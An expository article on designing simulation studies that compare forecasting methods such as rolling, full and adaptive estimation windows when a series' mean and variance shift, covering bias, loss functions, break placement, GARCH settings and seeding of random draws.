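# Simulation designs for comparing forecasting methods when the mean and variance shift: bias, variance, mean squared error and cumulative loss

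## Forecasting when the mean and the variance can shift

Forecasting methods use past observations of a series to estimate a property of its next value, such as its mean or the level it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Most methods assume that the past observations and the next one come from the same distribution, but economic series often violate this assumption. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2019) cites the mid-1980s, when the volatility of several macroeconomic series fell sharply, and the Great Recession two decades later, when the relationships among such series changed abruptly.

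A forecaster who suspects that the mean or variance has shifted has to decide how much past data to use. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) describes this as a difficult problem without a fully satisfactory solution. Statisticians often compare the many partial solutions on simulated series whose true mean and variance they set. These comparisons are quick to run, but the results are hard to interpret because the same method can rank first on one measure of error and last on another.

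### A level that jumps

The first test case in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) is a series of 2,000 independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is 1 for the first 1,000 draws and 2 for the rest. The forecaster sees the values one at a time, has no warning of the change, and tries to estimate the mean of the next value.

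Two simple methods are available. A rolling window averages a fixed number of the latest observations, here 250, or about a year of trading days. The full window averages everything so far. Before the jump both are right on average and differ only in how much they wobble. An average of n independent values has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, so by date 1,000 the full window is typically off by about 0.016 and the rolling window by about 0.032. More data is simply better while nothing changes. After the jump the picture is very different:

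| Forecast for date | True level | Rolling window of 250, on average | Full window, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,001 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,101 | 2 | 1.40 | 1.09 |
| 1,251 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

No method could have forecast date 1,001 better, because no observation from the new level existed yet. The rolling window then drops one observation from the old level at each date, and after 250 dates it contains only observations from the new level. The full window keeps every observation, so its forecast at the end of the series is still half a unit too low, even though the window includes 999 observations from the new level.

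A much shorter window of 10 observations would recover from the jump in 10 dates, but its forecasts would have a standard deviation of 0.16 at every date, five times that of the 250-observation window, even during long stretches without a shift. Stale data cause *bias* by pulling the forecast towards a level that no longer holds, while too little data cause high *variance* because the forecast depends heavily on the last few draws. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Huang and Wang, 2023) describes the trade-off in these terms and adds that the best window is short in turbulent periods and long in calm ones, but forecasters don't know which kind of period they are in. In the paper's study of nurse staffing, based on visits to New York City emergency departments, relying on data more than six months old cost twice as much as relying on the previous week alone.

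Even a forecaster who knows the date of a jump can do better by keeping data from before it, if the jump is small and few observations have followed it. When the level jumps from 1 to 2, discarding the earlier data is correct almost at once. But suppose the level moves only from 1 to 1.1, and ten new observations have come in. Their average has a typical error of 0.16. The average of the 250-observation window, which includes 240 observations from before the jump, has a typical error of about 0.10, because its bias is small and it varies little. Li and colleagues credit Pesaran and Timmermann with showing in 2007 that observations from before a break can remain useful in this way. Old data can also become relevant again. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* notes that in the financial crisis the short windows then in use did not reflect past turbulence.

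No fixed window length suits all of these cases, so adaptive methods choose the length from the data at each date. Huang and Wang's method, SAWS, looks for the longest window that does not perform markedly worse on recent data than the shorter windows inside it, with a preset threshold for "markedly". Li and colleagues' method, BAWS, uses the same procedure but computes the threshold by resampling the data (the bootstrap).

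### Targets, outcomes and losses

A *break* is a date at which the mean, the variance or both change abruptly, and a *regime* is a stretch of time in which both stay constant. A series with m breaks has m + 1 regimes, so the example, with one break, has two. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews the standard regression set-up of this kind, in which the break dates are unknown and the variance of the errors may change on the same dates as the coefficients.

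The *target* is the true quantity that the forecaster wants to estimate at a given date. So far it has been the mean. A bank is more likely to want a high quantile of its losses, which finance calls Value-at-Risk (VaR). The 95% VaR is the level that the loss will stay below with 95% probability. For the series above, it is 1.82 before the jump and 2.82 after.

The effect of a break on forecast bias depends on the target. If the standard deviation doubled from 0.5 to 1 and the level stayed at 1, the full window's forecast of the mean would remain unbiased, but the true 95% quantile would rise from 1.82 to 2.64. A jump in the level biases the forecasts of both targets, but by different amounts. At date 2,000, half of the full window's data come from before the break, and its forecast of the mean is too low by 0.5. Its forecast of the 95% quantile is too low by only about 0.18, since the largest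 values in the mixed sample come almost entirely from the new regime.

A *forecast* is the number issued for a date on the strength of earlier observations, and the *outcome* is the value that then occurs. A *loss* turns the two into a penalty. (Statisticians also say "scoring function"; lower is better.) For the mean the usual choice is squared loss. With outcome x and forecast f it is

(x − f)²

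so a forecast of 1.2 followed by an outcome of 2.3 costs 1.1² = 1.21. The expected squared loss equals the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between f and the true mean. The forecaster has no influence over the variance, so the best available forecast is the mean itself.

For a quantile at level α, with forecast v, the usual choice is the check loss:

α × (x − v) if the outcome x is at or above v,

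(1 − α) × (v − x) if x is below v.

Suppose the forecast of the 95% quantile is 1.82. An outcome of 2.30, which is 0.48 above the forecast, gives a loss of 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.456. An outcome of 1.34, the same distance below, gives a loss of 0.05 × 0.48 = 0.024, one nineteenth as much. This asymmetry makes the 95% quantile the best forecast. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the loss by 0.95 per unit when the outcome is above it and increases the loss by 0.05 per unit when the outcome is below it. These effects balance on average when 5% of outcomes are above the forecast.

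Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a loss *consistent* for a target when reporting the true target minimises the expected loss, and argues that comparisons can be seriously misleading when the loss and target do not match. Squared loss is consistent for the mean and check loss for the quantile. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) restates Gneiting's result that each belongs to a family of losses with the same best forecast.

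### Two kinds of error

A forecast of 1.98 for date 1,251 is very good if the true level is 2. If the outcome is 2.6, the forecast's squared error is 0.0004 against the true level and about 0.38 against the outcome. Nearly all of the 0.38 comes from noise that no forecaster could have avoided.

Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, decomposes the expected squared forecast error for a class of economic forecasting regressions. Given what the forecaster knows at the time, this expected error is the variance of the coming shock plus the squared gap between the forecast and the true conditional mean. The shock variance is the same for every window length, so only the squared gap matters when choosing one. That gap cannot be computed on real data because it depends on the unknown true parameters, so Djogbenou replaces them with estimates from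 a much longer pilot window.

The noise term does not change which method has the lower expected squared loss at a given date, but it makes the relative difference smaller. In the example, it adds 0.25 to both methods' losses at every date. At date 1,251, the full window's expected squared error against the target is about 0.64 and the rolling window's is 0.001, a ratio of 640. Against the outcome, the errors are 0.89 and 0.251, a ratio of about 3.5. Before the jump, the rolling window's expected squared error is four times the full window's against the target (0.001 versus 0.00025), but only 0.3% higher against the outcome.

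### Why one real series does not settle the matter

That last figure suggests that a real record can provide little evidence about which window forecasts better. Consider testing, from outcomes alone, whether the full window beats the 250-observation window in a calm regime like the first one. By a rough calculation, a forecaster would need more than 5,000 dates before the average difference in squared loss reached twice its standard error. For daily financial data, that is over twenty years without a break.

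Breaks produce much larger differences, but a real series contains only a few breaks, and different breaks may favour different methods. Rossi compares forecasts of US output growth by the Federal Reserve with those from a survey of professional forecasters. Around the Great Recession, the survey participants underestimated the severity of the fall by more than the Federal Reserve did, but the Federal Reserve then overestimated the recovery by more than the survey participants did. A comparison that ended in 2009 would therefore have led to a different conclusion from one that continued into the recovery.

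The ranking of window methods also changes from period to period. Li and colleagues forecast tail risk for the S&P 500 index of US shares from the end of 2006 to October 2025, using BAWS, SAWS, three rolling windows and the full window. BAWS had the lowest average loss over the whole period. SAWS had the lowest in the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, and a rolling window of 750 days had the lowest in the market turmoil around the 2025 US tariffs. It is hard to say how much of this reflects real differences between the methods and how much is luck, because each of these three episodes happened only once.

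In a simulation, the experimenter writes down a rule for generating the data, the *data-generating process*, and draws as many series from it as computing time allows. Each series, drawn independently of the others and forecast from start to end, is a *replication*; Li and colleagues use 1,000 for each of their settings with abrupt breaks. Because the experimenter chose the mean and variance, they know the target at every date and can compute the error against it directly. They can also change one feature, such as the size of a jump, while keeping the rest fixed. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, liken simulation to a controlled experiment and a test on a real data set to a case study.

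A simulation cannot show that real data resemble the data its rule generates. Its results hold for the simulated scenarios, and the choice of scenario can determine which method performs best. In the example, the 250-observation window performs respectably largely because each regime lasts 1,000 dates. If a break occurred every 100 dates, the window would always contain data from more than one regime after the first break. Siepe and colleagues warn that researchers who are not neutral may choose data-generating processes that suit a favoured method, and that the temptation is greater than in most experiments because changing the design takes almost no effort.

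### The five parts of a simulation plan

One protection is to fix the design in advance and report all of it. In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2017) divide the plan into five parts, abbreviated as ADEMP: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. They wrote for medical statisticians, but the scheme has proved useful elsewhere, and *Tidy simulation* (2025) still builds on it.

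These simulations test how well different methods of choosing the window work for forecasting a series whose mean or variance changes at unknown dates. Morris and colleagues distinguish studies that show a method can work from studies designed to make it fail. A comparison of windows can be either kind, depending on how hard the breaks are to handle.

The data-generating mechanism is the rule that produces the artificial series. It sets the number of regimes, when each begins, and the mean and variance within each. The experimenter knows these values, but the forecasting methods must not have access to them. One of the standard pitfalls that Morris and colleagues list is confusing the information available to the simulator with the information available to the estimator. Giving a method the break date, even indirectly through its tuning, would be an example.

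An estimand is the true quantity that a method is meant to estimate, which here is the mean or quantile at each date. Of the 100 medical simulation studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed, 64 mainly targeted an estimand and only three targeted predictive performance. A simulated forecasting contest can assess both by scoring the same forecast against the known estimand and against the outcome.

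The methods compared are the rolling, full and adaptive windows, along with any others worth comparing. Morris and colleagues ask for serious contenders, but would also include a flawed method if practitioners use it often. That is a good reason to include a fixed 250-day window, even when nobody expects it to perform best.

Performance measures such as average bias, variance, mean squared error and cumulative loss summarize the errors from all dates and replications. They are estimates, so another set of random draws would give slightly different values.

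Of the five parts, Morris and colleagues observe, researchers usually spend the most planning time on the data-generating mechanism.

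## Generating the artificial series

A generator for independent data with abrupt breaks needs only a list of break dates and a mean and standard deviation for each regime. The value at date t is

x_t = μ_t + σ_t × z_t

where z_t is a new draw from a standard normal distribution, and μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the regime in force at date t.

Li and colleagues use this procedure in three settings, A1 to A3. Each setting has 1,000 replications of a series with 2,000 observations, and forecasting begins at date 501. The methods forecast the mean and the 95% VaR.

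| Setting | Dates | Mean | Standard deviation | True 95% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1–1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.82 |
| | 1,001–2,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.82 |
| A2 | 1–800 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.82 |
| | 801–1,400 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| | 1,401–2,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.82 |
| A3 | 1–800 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.82 |
| | 801–1,400 | 0 | 1 | 1.64 |
| | 1,401–2,000 | 2 | 0.7 | 3.15 |

A1 is the series from the previous section, with one jump. A2 has two breaks in its mean, the first downward. A3 has the same break dates and means as A2, but its variance also changes on those dates, from 0.25 to 1 and then to 0.49. The set does not include a series without breaks or one in which only the variance changes.

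### Regime length and the first forecast date

How often a rolling window has to work with stale data depends on its length relative to that of the regimes. For A1 to A3, the shares of forecast dates on which each window contains data from an earlier regime are:

| Setting | Window of 250 | Window of 500 | Window of 750 | Full window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| A2 and A3 | 33% | 67% | 80% | 80% |

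In A2 and A3 the last two regimes are 600 dates long, so the 750-date window always includes data from an earlier regime and is stale as often as the full window. With regimes of 1,500 dates, it would be stale half the time. For daily data, 600 dates is about two and a half years, which is hard to defend as a more natural regime length than one year or six.

Forecasting starts at date 501, when the windows of 250 and 500 have all the data they need, but the window of 750 does not until date 751. Li and colleagues use the full window in its place until then, so two of the competing methods are identical for the first 250 of the 1,500 forecast dates. The starting date also determines how many forecast dates before the first break are included in the averages. There are 500 in A1 and 300 in each of A2 and A3.

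Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, places the break at the very end of the estimation sample and evaluates only the next ten forecasts. Earlier experiments by Pesaran and Timmermann put the break much further back. Even at the tenth forecast, half of a 20-observation rolling window predates the break. Rolling windows rarely beat the full window in this design.

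Short windows do much better in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013). The forecasts there run from date 100 to 150 and the break comes at date 110, so a 20-observation window contains no pre-break data for about half of the dates after the break. When the intercept of the series jumps by 0.8, this window's root mean squared forecast error is 12% below the full window's, and for a jump of 2.8 it is more than 40% below. The two studies also differ in the sizes of their breaks, so timing is probably only part of the explanation, but a design that stops ten dates after a break leaves little time for a short window's main advantage to appear.

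### The size and direction of a break

A jump of 1 in the mean is large if the standard deviation is 0.5 and almost invisible if it is 5. It is therefore useful to divide the jump by the standard deviation. When the variance changes on the same date, there are two standard deviations to choose from:

| Break | Jump in the mean | In old standard deviations | In new standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
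| A1, date 1,001 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| A2, date 801 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| A2, date 1,401 | +2 | 4 | 4 |
| A3, date 801 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| A3, date 1,401 | +2 | 2 | 2.9 |

The two breaks in A3 are equally large relative to the old standard deviation, but the second is almost three times as large as the first relative to the new one.

A calculation by Li and colleagues helps to decide which unit is more informative. Take a window that contains m observations from before a break and n from after it, and compare the average of the whole window with the average of the n new observations alone. The gap between these averages is what an adaptive method for the mean can detect. Dividing the expected gap by its standard deviation gives

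|μ_new − μ_old| / √(σ_old²/m + σ_new²/n).

Ten dates after a break, a window of 250 has m = 240 observations from before the break and n = 10 from after it. The ratio is then 6.2 for the first break and 12.4 for the second in A2, and 3.1 and 8.7 in A3. The new standard deviation matters more here than the old one, because nearly all the noise comes from the ten new observations. The old one would matter more if the window held few observations from before the break.

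So A3 differs from A2 in more than its variance. Its first mean break is half as visible as the same break in A2, and its second is about 30% less visible. If an adaptive method does worse in A3, the cause may be noisier estimates or slower detection of the mean breaks, and comparing the two settings cannot separate these effects.

At the first break in A3, the fall in the mean lowers the 95% quantile by 1, but the rise in the standard deviation increases it by 0.82. The VaR target therefore falls only from 1.82 to 1.64, so adapting slowly adds little error. This is probably the main reason why the 250-observation window has a mean absolute bias of 0.08 for VaR in A3, compared with 0.18 in A2.

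Direction matters as well, though not for forecasts of the mean, where upward and downward jumps cause errors of the same size. For the 95% quantile, with a standard deviation of 0.5 throughout, the approximate errors are:

| Old data in a window of 250 | After an upward jump of 1 | After a downward jump of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 125 observations | 0.18 too low | 0.82 too high |
| 25 observations | 0.03 too low | 0.31 too high |

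After a downward jump, the largest values in the window are old and keep the estimated quantile high until almost all of them have dropped out. A1 has only an upward jump, so it is a lenient test of slow methods for VaR. Also running each setting with every mean jump reversed would correct for this with little extra work.

### Controls and a factorial design

Hännikäinen changes one feature of the series at a time. In these experiments, each value equals a constant, plus a coefficient times the previous value, plus a random shock. The baseline has a constant of 1, a coefficient of 0.5 and a shock standard deviation of 1.5. One experiment keeps all three unchanged. Two experiments change only the shock standard deviation, to 4.5 or 0.5. Two more change only the constant, to 1.5 or 0.5, which moves the mean of the series from about 2 to about 3 or 1.

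The full window does particularly well in the experiment without a break and in the two with only a variance break. Hännikäinen explains that forecasts are nearly unbiased in all three, so a longer window reduces the estimation error and adds almost no bias. A design with only joint breaks in mean and variance could not have shown this.

However, changing one coefficient can change several features of the series. Another experiment raises the coefficient on the previous value from 0.25 to 0.75. Leaving aside the data revisions also included in the design, this raises the mean from 1.3 to 4, raises the standard deviation from 1.5 to 2.3, and makes the series more persistent. A large effect in this experiment could come from any of these three changes.

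The control without a break shows what a method costs when its protection turns out to be unnecessary. Eklund and colleagues include such controls by pairing every value of the intercept before the break with every value after it, equal values among them. When nothing changes, the root mean squared forecast error exceeds the full window's by these amounts:

- 1% for an average of the forecasts from all window lengths;
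- 2% for a rolling window of 60;
- 9% for a rolling window of 20;
- about 25% for an average of three methods that discount old data quickly.

The window of 20 is still 2–3% worse than the full window when the intercept shifts by 0.4, but 12% better when it shifts by 0.8. The two windows therefore perform equally well at some shift between 0.4 and 0.8.

Experiments that change one feature at a time cannot show whether a variance break alters the effect of a mean break. A factorial design can, because it runs every combination. The following version uses the break dates of A2 and A3 and adds one more row to deal with the problem of visibility:

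| Version | Means | Standard deviations | Mean jumps in new standard deviations | True 95% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1.82, 1.82, 1.82 |
| Mean only (A2) | 1, 0, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 4 | 1.82, 0.82, 2.82 |
| Variance only | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 0.7 | 0, 0 | 1.82, 2.64, 2.15 |
| Both (A3) | 1, 0, 2 | 0.5, 1, 0.7 | 1, 2.9 | 1.82, 1.64, 3.15 |
| Both, rescaled | 1, −1, 1.8 | 0.5, 1, 0.7 | 2, 4 | 1.82, 0.64, 2.95 |

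The first four rows separate the effects of breaks in the mean from those of changes in the variance. The error in A2 minus the error without a break is the effect of the mean breaks at constant variance. The error in A3 minus the error when only the variance changes is the effect of the mean breaks when the variance changes too. The difference between these two effects is the interaction.

For a fixed window that forecasts the mean, the interaction in mean squared error must be zero, because the bias depends only on the means, the variance of the forecast depends only on the standard deviations, and the two contributions add. Testing whether the simulated interaction is zero is therefore a useful check on the code. The published results are consistent with this, since the 250-observation window's mean absolute bias for the mean is 0.25 in both A2 and A3. For a quantile or an adaptive window,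 the interaction may not be zero.

The last row enlarges the mean jumps of A3 to match those of A2 when measured in new standard deviations. Ten dates after each break, the visibility ratios are 6.3 and 12.1, close to the 6.2 and 12.4 of A2. If an adaptive method for the mean still does worse here than in A2, poor visibility is no longer a good explanation. The match is imperfect because the jumps are now 4 and 2.8 old standard deviations and the VaR targets differ, so the comparison is less direct for VaR forecasts.

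In all these versions the mean and the variance break on the same dates, which is realistic for some data. Boniece, Horváth and Trapani (2026), in *Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces*, cite evidence that the level, variability and cyclical behaviour of industrial production growth changed jointly in several large economies. But when the dates coincide, we can't tell which change caused an adaptive method to shorten its window. Moving the variance breaks to dates 1,100 and 1,700, halfway through the second and third regimes, would let us distinguish the two causes.

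### Fixed or random break dates

The breaks in A1 to A3 fall on the same dates in all 1,000 replications. The target at a given date is therefore the same in every replication, so averaging the forecasts date by date shows how quickly each method recovers from each break. However, the results strictly apply only to those break dates.

Boniece and colleagues varied the date of the break to find out how much it matters. They study procedures for detecting changes in a series, not forecasting it, but the design problem is the same. With 100 historical observations, they placed the change 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 observations into the monitoring period. When only the mean changed, a competing procedure designed for such changes did best at the latest dates. When the mean, variance and persistence changed together, their own procedure was competitive and often faster.

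Eklund and colleagues draw the break dates at random. In their simplest design, the level of the series changes at each date with a probability that ranges from 0.01 to 0.5 across experiments. Each jump is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, or from a narrower range, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Each series has 300 observations, and forecasts start at date 100.

Random break dates produce regimes of very uneven length. With p = 0.01, the average regime lasts 100 dates, but half end within 69 dates and about 18% within 20, while 8% last longer than 250. The jumps also vary widely in size. With a range of −1 to 1, half are smaller than 0.5 in absolute value. Averages over such a design therefore include many breaks that no method could detect or would need to detect.

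The results also depend on whether the jumps accumulate. In this design each jump adds to the previous level, so the level wanders. With p = 0.1 and the widest range of jumps, the level's standard deviation after 300 dates is about 3.2. Very old data are then nearly useless, and the 20-observation window's root mean squared forecast error is only 41% of the full window's. In another of their designs, each break replaces the old intercept with a new draw from a fixed range, so the series keeps returning to similar levels. The short window then forecasts less accurately than the full window in many cases, especially when the range is narrow. Part of this difference may arise because the forecaster also has to estimate a second coefficient in that design.

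Random break dates make bias hard to measure because each replication has its own target. If upward and downward jumps are equally likely, forecasts that are too low in some replications offset forecasts that are too high in others, so even a method that reacts very slowly can have an average error close to zero. To avoid this, the experimenter can align the replications by the number of dates since the last break and reverse the sign of the errors after downward jumps. This stops being useful when breaks are as frequent as one every two dates.

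It is reasonable to use fixed break dates to study how a method recovers after a break, and random dates to check that its ranking does not depend on when the breaks occur. The number of breaks can stay fixed even when their dates are random. In A1, drawing the date of the single break uniformly between 800 and 1,200 would be enough to test how sensitive the results are to the break date.

Li and colleagues also run settings in which the mean changes gradually instead of on particular dates. It either follows a sine wave over the 2,000 dates or takes a small random step at every date. The random steps have a standard deviation of 0.022, but they add up to a typical difference of 0.35 between levels 250 dates apart. In these settings, a rolling window always contains some stale data.

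### Dependent data and GARCH

In most economic series, successive values are correlated. When the correlation is positive, each new observation adds less information about the mean than an independent one would. If the correlation between values k periods apart is φ^k, the variance of the average of a long series is about (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times what it would be for independent data.

One experiment by Boniece and colleagues raises φ from 0.3 to 0.85 while keeping the mean and variance of the series fixed. An average of 250 observations is about as precise as an average of 135 independent observations before the break, but only 20 after it. So a forecaster's estimate of the mean can become much less reliable even when the mean and variance stay the same.

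For financial losses, dependence is more often a matter of volatility, since large movements tend to follow large movements. GARCH models describe this by letting today's variance depend on yesterday's variance and on yesterday's squared outcome. Li and colleagues simulate daily losses L_t with

σ_t² = 0.00001 + 0.04 × L_{t−1}² + γ × σ_{t−1}².

The loss is σ_t times a random shock drawn from a slightly skewed, heavy-tailed distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The coefficient γ is 0.7 for the first 1,000 dates and 0.95 for the remaining 1,000.

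The sum of the two coefficients, 0.04 + γ, measures persistence, which is the share of any excess variance that remains after one day on average. It rises from 0.74 to 0.99. The long-run variance is the constant divided by one minus this sum:

- before the break, 0.00001 / 0.26 = 0.0000385, a daily standard deviation of 0.6%;
- after the break, 0.00001 / 0.01 = 0.001, a daily standard deviation of 3.2%.

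The long-run variance therefore increases 26-fold, but the expected variance approaches this new level slowly. It closes only 1% of the remaining gap each day, so it takes about 69 days to get halfway.

| Days after the change | Expected variance, relative to the old level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 3.4 |
| 69 | 13.5 |
| 250 | 24 |
| 500 | 25.8 |

This test differs greatly from A3, in which the variance quadruples from one day to the next. Here the coefficient changes abruptly, but the variance drifts, and in any single series it fluctuates widely around its expected path. A method has more time to adjust, but there is no period of constant variance. Given the past, the next day's VaR is proportional to σ_t, so the target also differs between replications, as it does with random break dates.

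The setting changes the long-run variance and the persistence together, whereas Boniece and colleagues change only the persistence. Their GARCH experiment changes the constant from 0.45 to 0.03, the coefficient on the squared outcome from 0.05 to 0.27, and the coefficient on the previous variance from 0.50 to 0.70. The long-run variance is 0.45/0.45 = 1 before the break and 0.03/0.03 = 1 after it, while persistence rises from 0.55 to 0.97. Half of any excess variance disappears in about one step before the break and in about 23 steps after it. Calm and turbulent stretches therefore become much longer, but the long-run average of the squared outcomes does not change.

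The distribution of the outcome can change even when its variance stays fixed. The shocks in this experiment come from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. With the new coefficients, the expected fourth power of the outcome is no longer finite. Extreme values become more prominent, and the overall quantiles can move.

The same idea would separate the two changes in the setting of Li and colleagues. Lowering the constant to 0.000000385 when γ rises to 0.95 would keep the long-run variance at its old level and change only the persistence. Keeping γ at 0.7 and raising the constant to 0.00026 would produce the 26-fold increase in variance without the slow drift, since the half-life would be just over two days. These two variants, the original setting and a control without a break would make a second factorial design.

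### Adding a break to an unchanged series

The versions in a factorial design are easiest to compare if they share the same random draws. For independent data, the experimenter simply draws z_1 to z_2,000 once and uses them with each set of means and standard deviations, so that the series differ only where their means or standard deviations differ. Shared draws also reduce the random error in the comparison.

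This property is easy to lose by accident in more complex software. A starting value, the seed, determines the sequence of random numbers a program draws. If the program uses one of those numbers to place a break, every later draw shifts by one position. The series with the break then also has different random values from the series without it, so a difference in forecast error may have nothing to do with the break.

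*SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that generates a base series and then applies changes to it, such as breaks in level or variance, outliers or missing values. Before generating anything, the library draws one seed for each base series and one each for breaks, outliers and missing values. It draws all of them even if the user has switched the changes off, so switching one on cannot alter the base series or the other changes. An automated test confirms, for all 32 of the library's generators, that the values before the first break are the same with and without the break.

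Such tests are useful because some generators in earlier versions of the library drew all three kinds of change from one sequence, so adding one kind could move another. Sprangers and colleagues reviewed 11 other generators and found none that guaranteed an unchanged base series. They work for the company that develops SynForecast, and they judged the other tools against SynForecast's design goals.

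Their own experiment uses monthly series of 144 observations with seasonal patterns, in five sets of 300. Each series has a second version with one level shift of three times the typical standard deviation. The methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions:

- Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month of the last observed year.
- AutoETS automatically selects an exponential smoothing model and fits it to the whole history.
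- NHITS is a neural network whose input here is the last 18 observations.

The error measure is the mean absolute scaled error, which divides the average absolute error by that of one-year-back forecasts on the past data. Without a break, NHITS had the lowest error at 0.716, followed by AutoETS at 0.807 and Seasonal Naive at 1.012. The break increased these errors by the following amounts:

| Position of the break | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
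|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecasts start | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 36 months before | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| 6 months after | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

The figures for Seasonal Naive follow from the number of months in which the forecast misses the new level. If the break comes six months before the forecasts start, half of the last observed year is at the old level, so 12 of the 18 monthly forecasts repeat an outdated value. If the break comes six months after the start, the forecasts miss the new level in the last 12 of the 18 months, so the increase is the same, 1.14. If the break comes one month before the start, 17 of the 18 forecasts are outdated, and the increase is 17/12 of 1.14, or 1.62.

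AutoETS does slightly worse even when the break is six years back, because it fits the whole history, but it does far better than the others when the break is six months back. NHITS is almost unaffected when the break is well outside its 18-month input. The increase of 0.33 at exactly 18 months is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.23 across the five sets.

Which method is most accurate depends on the position of the break. With a break 36 months back, NHITS is still the most accurate, with an error of 0.73 against 0.88 for AutoETS. With a break six months back, its error is 2.11, more than twice the 0.96 of AutoETS. Testing only one of these positions would have led to a misleading conclusion about which method handles level shifts better.

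The library can also add variance breaks, but the published experiment covers only level shifts of a single relative size. To repeat it for the variance, an experimenter would need to scale each change to the series, because the same absolute change is large for one series and trivial for another. In the GARCH setting, each day's variance depends on the day before, so the experimenter has to change the coefficient in the generator itself. Using the same seed with and without the change still keeps the two series identical up to the break.

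## Choosing and tuning the forecasting methods to compare

Each method may use only the outcomes before the date it forecasts and constants that the experimenter fixed in advance, such as a window length. The one exception is a benchmark that uses the true break dates, which shows how much error would remain if break detection were perfect.

### Fixed ways of weighting the past

The full and rolling windows belong in the comparison because forecasters use them and their errors are easy to calculate. Using several rolling lengths, as Li and colleagues do with 250, 500 and 750, helps because a single length may suit the regimes by luck.

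Exponential down-weighting uses every past observation, giving each one γ times the weight of the one after it, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a forecast of the mean is about as precise as an average of 199 observations, and with γ = 0.95, as an average of 39. Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, point out that the variance of this forecast doesn't shrink to zero however long the series becomes, so the method can only help by reducing bias.

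A forecaster can average the forecasts from several windows instead of picking one. Equal weights on the three rolling windows above give the latest 250 observations 61% of the total weight, the 250 before them 28% and the oldest 250 11%. Pesaran and Pick calculate the effect of averaging over windows of every length from 5 to 100 when 100 observations are available. If the mean jumped by one standard deviation ten observations ago, averaging lowers the mean squared forecast error by 0.31 times the noise variance compared with using the full window. Without a break, averaging raises it by 0.008 times the noise variance.

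Averaging also shortens the typical window, and that alone might explain its success. Pesaran and Pick check this on weekly returns of 20 equity index futures. They average forecasts from ten windows of up to 156 weeks, with a mean length of about 85 weeks, and also test a single 85-week window. Averaging lowers root mean squared forecast error by only 0.4% relative to the 156-week window, and the single 85-week window achieves nearly 90% of that reduction. Any comparison that includes window averaging should also include a single window of the same mean length as a control.

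Now suppose that the mean stays at 1 but the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 1 after date 800. The table shows the standard deviation of each method's forecast of the mean. The method in the last row discards all data from before the true break date once there are data from after it.

| Method | No new observations | 10 new observations | 250 new observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full window | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
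| Rolling window of 250 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.063 |
| Average of rolling windows of 250, 500 and 750 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.040 |
| Exponential weights, γ = 0.99 | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.071 |
| Restart at the true break date | 0.018 | 0.316 | 0.063 |

All these forecasts of the mean are unbiased. The noisier data have almost no effect on the full-window forecast. They affect exponential weighting soonest because it relies most on the latest observations. But old data bias forecasts of the 95% quantile. After ten new observations, every method except the restart still forecasts it about 0.7 to 0.8 too low.

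### A benchmark with the true break dates

In A1, where the mean jumps once, from 1 to 2, restarting at the break is close to ideal. Its cumulative excess risk (CR), which for the mean is the squared gap between forecast and target summed over dates, is about 3.0. A third of this comes from date 1,001, when there are no data from after the break. The published CR is 17.9 for BAWS, the adaptive method, and 85.6 for the 250-observation window, so even BAWS could be improved considerably.

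The same benchmark performs poorly when only the variance changes. In the example above, restarting would accumulate a CR of about 7 over the 600 dates after the break, compared with 0.24 for the full window. A benchmark for the mean should therefore restart only when the mean changes, while a benchmark for the quantile should also restart when the variance changes.

Huang and Wang avoid this problem in their theory. They compare SAWS with an ideal forecaster who restarts at the beginning of each segment. For targets such as the mean, they define segments by movements in the target, so a change in variance alone does not start a new segment. A method can still have a lower error than this benchmark, because data from before a small jump can be useful.

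### Detecting a break and then re-estimating

A more traditional approach is to test for breaks and use only the data after the latest one. Pesaran and Pick simulate this with a standard sequential test on series of 100 observations. For jumps of up to 0.75 standard deviations, its mean squared forecast error exceeds that of window averaging by 0.11 to 0.16 times the noise variance. It does better than window averaging only when the jump reaches one standard deviation.

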